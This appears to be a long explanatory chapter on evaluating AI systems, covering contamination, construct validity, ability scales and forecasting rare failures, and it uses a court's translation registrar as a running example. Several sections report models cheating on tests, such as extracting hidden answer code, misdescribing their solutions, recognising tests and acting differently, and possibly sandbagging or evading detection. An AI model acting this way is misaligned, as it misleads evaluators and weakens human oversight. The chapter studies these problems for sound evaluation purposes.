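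The other method is to alter old questions so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. For example, a published headnote may state that the appeal is "dismissed", with *rejeté* in the French version. The designer changes "dismissed" to "allowed" and leaves the rest unchanged. A system that still writes *rejeté* has probably memorised the published French. This method keeps the difficulty almost constant, but it detects only fairly literal memorisation.

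In the 2026 *PotARCin* study, models did much worse on new puzzles than on well-known ones. Contamination may help explain the gap, although nobody has established how much of it is due to the new puzzles being harder. Another sign of contamination is an equal score on easy and hard problems, which Greenblatt noticed in some famous maths collections. A model that was solving the problems rather than remembering the answers would normally score lower on the hard ones.

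Neither method detects a shortcut that also works on the new questions, such as Claude's tendency to choose colours by their numbers in ConceptARC. To detect one, the tester has to change whatever the shortcut relies on.

### How cheating changed one score more than twentyfold

A learner can also get a point by exploiting the scorer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model did this so often that METR could not settle on a score. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

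METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model's score can depend on how the tester counts cheating. If a model attempts a task ten times, succeeds four times without cheating, cheats four times and fails twice without cheating, its success rate is 40% when cheating counts as failure and 80% when it counts as success. If the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of six, or 67%.

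None of these rates measures how often the model would have succeeded if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every attempt in which it cheated, which is probably too harsh, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have done. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated assumes the model cheats equally often on attempts it would have passed and attempts it would have failed.

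METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Excluding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR had few such tasks to begin with; only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, a tester can find the length at which a model starts to fail only by using tasks that it does fail. Without them, the data barely constrain where the fitted curve crosses 50%. As a result, the upper end of one interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR had already acknowledged in January 2026 that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not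 do.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

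The obvious fix is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so testers should say plainly which methods they forbid. Until the task is rerun, testers can at least publish all three figures, as METR did.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Some measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, while others look for signs of it in the model's internal activity.

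*OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, gave six models a safety test called "Respect warnings" and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. Anthropic's figures come from a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises this card. For each conversation in an audit, an automated investigator examined the internal activity behind it, and a language model judged whether recognising the test had shaped a real choice.

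| Models and setting | Evidence of recognition | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models in a safety test | Written reasoning | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six in real use | Written reasoning | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 in an audit | Internal activity | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 in an audit | Internal activity | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in an audit | Internal activity | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 in an audit | Internal activity | 43% |

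The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because they measure different things. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. The problem extends beyond American developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave better in a test. The model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where it guessed that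 the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. If so, many of these failures came from misreading the task. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The models may also have guessed the purpose correctly more often in the easier cases.

An experiment that changes only one line of the instructions gives better evidence of cause. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes it as very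 tentative.

A small effect like Fable 5.1's is hard to interpret. The model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, as a tester would hope, or it may have recognised the test without being told. Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on most of peralice's other tasks is also less reassuring than it looks, because closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions and had still exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

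The effect can also depend on the kind of conduct. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models each had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Averaged over 32 values, the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The increase also varied with the value, but the researchers had worded the rule differently for each value and could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. A result for one value may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would act on another.

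When a model recognises that it is being tested, this is a much bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A model that recognises a translation exam may try harder, which can bring its score closer to its competence, but it still has to know the French. In a test of honesty or obedience, recognising the test can make the model behave better or worse than it otherwise would. A good result therefore shows mainly that the model can behave well when it thinks someone is checking.

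A skill test can also understate what a model can do, because the model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model might do this on tests of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructs it to or because it expects lighter monitoring as a result. Testers can look for evidence of sandbagging in a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating.

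That kind of evidence is useful only while a model's reasoning reveals its aims. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably also have noticed anything worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

More realistic tests help, but apparently not for long. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at detecting artificial data and obstacles that look deliberate. A model can recognize even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Bieger and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that testing can be overt or covert, and occasional, like a school exam, or continual, like a sports coach's observation. Checking records of real use comes closest to covert, continual testing, although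 the cases will be less tidy and the users need to have agreed to it.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test but hardly anything about whether this made its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This criticism seems right. A reader who knows only that the figure is 43% cannot tell which way to correct the other results.

### Whether the test measures the right quality

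A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are new to the learner, the learner doesn't cheat, and the test is indistinguishable from real work. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. That quality, called the construct, usually can't be observed directly, as with reasoning or legal accuracy.

Suppose a vendor claims that its system has "legal accuracy" because its translations score well on BLEU. The registrar can check whether BLEU measures legal accuracy in three ways. If it does, lawyers who mark the same translations for legal mistakes should mostly agree with the scores. A sentence missing a crucial "not" should score much worse than one with a harmless synonym. Systems with better scores should also save her lawyers time on corrections. BLEU will probably fail the second check, because it measures similarity of wording,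 and one missing word changes the wording very little.

Psychologists call the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name a "jingle fallacy", as with the vendor's accuracy and the registrar's. A "jangle fallacy" is the reverse mistake of treating related things as different because their names differ. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop on AI measurement where both came up. Participants walked to different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with various claims, which revealed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or whether such systems have it.

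Many benchmarks have this problem. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers.

METR's time horizon may not show how long a job AI can do, though people often read it that way. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks used to measure it differ from real work in ways that METR itself has listed. A program can mark all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish mistakes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that choosing tasks a program can mark favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones people face at work.

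OpenAI's own figures support the objection. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, put its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful. But a horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another. Within OpenAI, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing a certain kind of software.

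Witkin goes further and says METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong. OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so success on real work was also rising quickly. METR's measure may well capture the direction of progress even if it gets the level wrong.

METR has since broadened its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but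 scoring them depends on people's judgement of what is useful, so it is again difficult to get markers to agree.

### The theory built into a benchmark

A benchmark's designer has to decide what would count as evidence of the ability, and that decision depends on theoretical assumptions. People who use BLEU assume that a good translation resembles an existing human translation. Those who use METR's measure assume that the longer a task takes humans, the harder it tends to be for a machine.

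*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that such theories change the field. Researchers treat a good score as evidence of the ability, so developers build systems that score well, and eventually people understand the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards. This differs from contamination because no answers need to leak. It also goes beyond the familiar problem that a measure stops working once people aim for it, because people's idea of what they wanted to measure also changes.

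Kalaitzidis proposes an audit to prevent this. The tester states the claimed ability, identifies the theory behind it, works out what that theory requires of a system, and checks whether a system without the required mechanism could still pass the test. His example is a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for machines that learn autonomously. On one theory of learning, a learner must correct itself continuously through feedback from its surroundings. The number of attempts it needs to master a task doesn't show whether it learns this way, because a system that learns differently could need just as few.

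The audit is useful when a claim is about mechanism. But Kalaitzidis also requires that a benchmark identify the mechanism uniquely, which hardly any black-box test could do. The mechanism doesn't matter to the registrar as long as the documents she will publish are translated correctly. Kalaitzidis expects independent auditors to reach similar conclusions, but he also counts their disagreements as findings, which makes the procedure hard to prove wrong.

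He says people should reject his idea if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as benchmarks designed by his method. That is a fair test, but one worked audit can't settle it. It also seems possible to escape the trap. When GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's makers didn't conclude that general intelligence was whatever Astra had, and METR has called its own figures unreliable. The danger is probably greater where testers have no outside check on a score. A court has such a check if it records how long its lawyers spend correcting translations, because it will notice if BLEU scores keep rising while the corrections take as long as before.

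## Predicting behaviour in situations that were not tested

Even a valid test covers only the documents in it. The registrar will use the translation system on judgments that nobody has written yet, so she has to infer how it will handle them from how it handled the tested documents.

### Two grounds for trust

She might trust the system because it has translated hundreds of headnotes well and she expects the next ones to be similar. Or she might trust it because tests suggest that it has the right concepts, which should also work in documents unlike any in the test. Bieger and colleagues wanted evidence about a general-purpose system's concepts because nobody can foresee all the tasks it will face. They argued that a score is a single data point, whereas an explanation applies to many situations.

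A test record is good evidence of future performance only if future documents resemble the tested ones, and the trial-count formula depends on the same condition. Suppose the court dismissed 98% of last year's appeals, and the system always writes *rejeté* ("dismissed"), regardless of the English text. It gets the outcome right in 98% of last year's headnotes. If a reform then leads the court to allow 40% of appeals, the system's accuracy on outcomes falls to 60%, although the system hasn't changed.

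This happens to real systems too. Bieger and colleagues mention neural networks that recognised ordinary images about as well as people do, but also identified objects in meaningless images. One classified a few orange stripes as a baseball with high confidence. The network that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravitation had the same weakness.

Evidence about concepts can also mislead. Suppose the designer has thoroughly checked that the system understands the concept of dismissing an appeal. Then an employment case arrives in which "the appellant was dismissed" means that she lost her job, and the system writes *rejetée* instead of *licenciée*. The system still understands that concept, but it didn't notice that "dismissed" meant something else here. Anyone who trusts a learner because it understands a concept is assuming that it will recognise when the concept applies and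 then use it, which GPT-4o failed to do with its rhyme scheme.

Each kind of evidence makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A large random sample of headnotes would probably have included an employment case, and changing "dismissed" to "allowed" in one old headnote would have exposed the system that always writes *rejeté*. For routine documents, the registrar can rely mostly on the record. Just after the law changes, there is no relevant record, so she has to rely on the evidence about concepts and have her lawyers check more of the output.

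### Predicting success from ability and demand

A record would be more useful if the registrar could measure how much more a new document requires than the old ones did. Exam designers do something like this by placing tasks and test takers on the same scale. A common formula for the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − demand)))

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks become more demanding. When ability equals demand, the chance is 50%. For a learner with an ability of 3 and a steepness of 1.5, the formula gives:

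| Demand of the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 5 | 5% |

With a steepness of 3, the learner would succeed 95% of the time at demand 2 and 5% at demand 4. A steep curve makes individual results easier to predict, because fewer tasks fall in the uncertain range. METR's curve for time horizons has the same form, with the logarithm of the time a human takes as the demand and the logarithm of the model's horizon as the ability.

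To predict success on a new task, the tester needs to know how demanding the task is before anyone has tried it. Exam designers usually estimate a question's demand from how many test takers fail it, which can't be done for a new question. The resulting scale also depends on who took the test. This works fairly well for people, who change little from one year to the next, but the population of AI models changes every few months.

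### Rating tasks on general scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate the demands of a task from its text. They wrote 18 rubrics, which are sets of instructions for rating a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill or knowledge.

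Zhou and colleagues record how unusual each question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. They also record its volume, based on how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy additions marked as a single question, right only if all ten are right, are harder than one addition but require no better grasp of numbers. The third measure is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

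Each rubric describes the levels and gives three examples of each. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample and agree on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This shows that the model applies the rubrics much as people do, although people could also be wrong about what makes a question hard for a machine.

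To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

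An ability measured this way depends much less on the choice of questions than an average score does. Llama's average on the natural science questions was 62%. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and the ability would still be 4.3.

A profile can also explain a failure. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, so comparing the averages would predict success. But the task needs level 4 on the second scale, where the system has level 2, and its other abilities can't make up for the difference. With a steepness of 1.5, the formula gives it a 5% chance of success on that scale. A designer would know which ability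 to improve, and a user could look for a version of the task that demands less of it.

### How well the scales predict

To make predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate small program for each model they test. The program takes a question's 18 demand levels and the figure for guessing, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. According to *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, the program is a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees.

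They applied the method to 15 language models and compared it with programs that predict success from the text of the question, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to do this. On new questions from familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best of these programs, and the estimated chances of success were closer to the actual rates. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, predictions based on the ratings were substantially better. This is probably because a program that reads the text learns cues specific to the tasks it has seen, such as the typical wording of a chemistry question, whereas a high demand for logical reasoning means much the same in any task.

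When Microsoft announced the work in 2025, it reported that predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were about 88% accurate. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models answered correctly, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.

The new tasks in these experiments were still text benchmark questions. Few required much reasoning about other minds or about space, so the scales may poorly predict performance on work that depends on either. A very capable model also fails too few questions to show the limit of its ability, which is the problem METR had with long tasks. The scales can be extended upwards without changing the older results much, which is an advantage over percentages.

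Behaviour also depends on more than ability. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), an earlier proposal of this kind, describes a system by its biases and robustness as well as its capabilities. For example, a system that avoids objects of a certain colour may fail an easy task that involves one. If the system for English and Mizo keeps "evidence" in English because it is biased towards the English word, a profile that covers only abilities will make it look worse at vocabulary than it is.

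### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A success rate of 99.9% may be enough for one headnote, but a system that translates a million sentences will encounter some that it is unusually likely to get wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., Anthropic, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such cases from a much smaller test.

Their method measures how close the model came to failing. Suppose the designer is worried that the system will write *rejeté* when the court has allowed the appeal. For each test sentence, she can calculate the probability of that mistake from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, even if the model never makes it. She then looks at the sentences where the mistake is most probable and at how the highest probability grows as she tests more sentences.

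In this invented example, the worst of 100 sentences has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Testing ten times as many sentences has shrunk the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If that pattern continues, she can forecast the worst case in larger collections.

| Sentences | Worst chance of writing *rejeté* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
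| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

An ordinary test of 1,000 sentences would almost certainly have shown no mistakes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that among the worst cases, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities so that the forecast depends less on a single sentence. The idea comes from the statistics of extremes, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

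Jones and colleagues forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They reported that 86% of their forecasts of the worst case were within a factor of ten of the true probability. With an error of up to that size, the true figure in the invented example could be anywhere between 1 in 34 and 1 in 3,400. The registrar couldn't use such a rough estimate to decide whether the system meets an exact limit, but the designer could use it to spot a problem that the test didn't show, early enough to fix it.

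The forecast assumes that later sentences come from the same source as the tested ones and that the worst cases keep following the same line. Butler and Finelli would presumably have objected to the second assumption, since nobody can check it at the extreme without running the larger test. An adversary breaks the first assumption by choosing his sentences. The method can also miss a failure that has a separate trigger, as with the model that became hostile mainly when a certain phrase appeared. For a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as giving dangerous advice, the designer has to estimate the probability by sampling many answers to each query, which takes a lot of computation when the probability is low.

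### How people guess what a model can do

Most users never see a forecast or an ability profile. They try a system a few times and guess how it will perform on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of how seeing one question answered correctly or incorrectly changes people's expectations about another, using questions from 79 tasks.

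People's guesses were consistent enough for a program to predict them. Such guesses would be reasonably accurate about another person, since someone who can solve a difficult equation can usually add fractions too. But a language model's successes and failures follow a different pattern. When Vafa and colleagues predicted which questions people would give each model, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse on those questions than less capable ones, especially where mistakes had serious consequences.

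In an invented case, clerks have 100 documents to translate. A weak system would translate 60 of them correctly, but its failures are so obvious that the clerks use it for only 50, of which it gets 45 right. A stronger system would translate 80 correctly, and the clerks are impressed enough to use it for 90, of which it gets 74 right. If a correct translation saves one hour and a mistake wastes four, the weak system saves 45 − 5 × 4 = 25 hours. The stronger one saves only 74 − 16 × 4 = 10, because the clerks use it for documents they should have translated themselves.

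Dreyfuss and Raux found in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume the maths questions they find hard are also hard for AI. Someone who assumes this will expect a model that solves a hard problem to solve easier ones, and will lose a lot of confidence in a model that fails an easy one. In the experiments, however, the AI's results were unrelated to how hard people found the questions.

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions, so people's guesses may be right more often, but users may also stop looking for the mistakes that remain. In the Swiss comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much lower on press releases than on headnotes. A clerk who has seen flawless French headnotes might still reasonably trust the press releases, because they are in plainer language. The registrar could show her clerks some typical failures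 along with the successes, and tell them which kinds of document nobody has tested.

### Earning confidence in a system that changes itself

All these predictions assume that the learner stays the same between testing and use. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) considers systems that change themselves and get better at doing so. Some researchers had proposed that such a system should prove mathematically that a change is safe before making it. Steunebrink and colleagues doubt this would work, because a proof depends on its assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always incomplete. Löb's theorem in logic also makes it hard for a system that relies on proofs to verify that its successors are reliable. Finding useful changes that can be proved safe could also take far too much computation.

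Steunebrink and colleagues want the changes a system makes to itself to be small, tentative and reversible. The system adds new knowledge without overwriting what it already has, and at first uses the new knowledge only to make predictions. If the predictions keep coming true, the new knowledge may begin to influence what the system does. If they don't, the system eventually deletes it. This protects existing knowledge, but accurate new knowledge could still help the system do something its owners have forbidden, so they also want people to test regularly whether the system understands its goals and constraints.

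In these tests, the system has to work under pressure, close to the point where it would break a rule. For the court, the designer could give the system a very long judgment, a tight time limit and an instruction never to leave anything out. A system that understands the instruction should report that it can't finish, while one that doesn't might silently skip a few pages. Testing should start where failure does little harm. Steunebrink and colleagues also want someone to decide what to do after each result, such as using the system, teaching it more, scrapping it or correcting the instructions.

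"Testing AI Learners" judges understanding partly by whether a system can use something in a new way. Shown an upside-down table, a system with little understanding can only say whether it is a table. A system with more understanding might add that somebody could turn it over and use it, or climb on it to reach a high shelf. The paper also considers how performance falls as conditions get worse. A sudden collapse is less worrying if the system warns people that it is losing confidence.

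The proposal reports no experiments, although it cites an earlier system called AERA as a proof of concept. It also doesn't fit today's language models well, because training adjusts a huge number of weights at once. A designer can still apply most of it to whole versions of a model. She can run the new version beside the old one without publishing its translations, compare the two for a month, and keep the old version in case she needs it.

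Small changes can add up to a large one. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one after 100 independent changes is 63%. The designer should compare each version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the previous one. If she accepts any version that is at most half a point worse than the last, 20 updates could lower the score by ten points even if each one passes.

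Steunebrink and colleagues wanted people to build this confidence before a system becomes too powerful or capable of deception. In the talk *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) called this limit the "deadline of control", which passes once a system can stop people from switching it off. Current models already recognise many tests, so testers may have less time than the proposal assumed, at least for tests that depend on the system behaving naturally.

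### What to retest after a change

How much the designer has to retest depends on what changed, and each kind of self-improvement calls for different tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists several ways AI systems now help improve themselves: they revise their outputs, adapt their harnesses during use, train on data they have generated, and increasingly do AI research.

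| What the system changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Its draft, before delivering it | The quality of final outputs, including whether revision introduces new mistakes |
| Its harness, such as its notes or tools | The whole system on its usual tasks, long documents, and whether it respects limits on what it may access |
| Its weights, by training on its own data | The new skill, old skills, confidence in its answers, and conduct on unrelated tasks |
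| The design of its successor | Everything, including memory and context limits, as for a new system |

Training on something as narrow as insecure code can have broad effects, so the designer should test unrelated conduct even after a small amount of training. The designer should also repeat the tests that put the system under pressure after any change to the weights or the harness, since a new skill or tool may give the system another way to break an existing rule.

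The general scales can help her choose a small set of questions to run first. Zhou and colleagues got similar ability profiles when they used only a small sample of their questions, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose smaller tests. If the system's ability on one scale has changed, she can test that ability in full. A small set can't rule out rare failures, though.

She also needs new questions, because a system that keeps whichever changes raise its score will gradually fit itself to the test, even if it never sees the answers. The system must not be able to edit the questions, the scoring or the rule for going back to an earlier version. Steunebrink and colleagues similarly let people revise the system's goals but require that the system be unable to rewrite the part of itself that turns those goals into plans.
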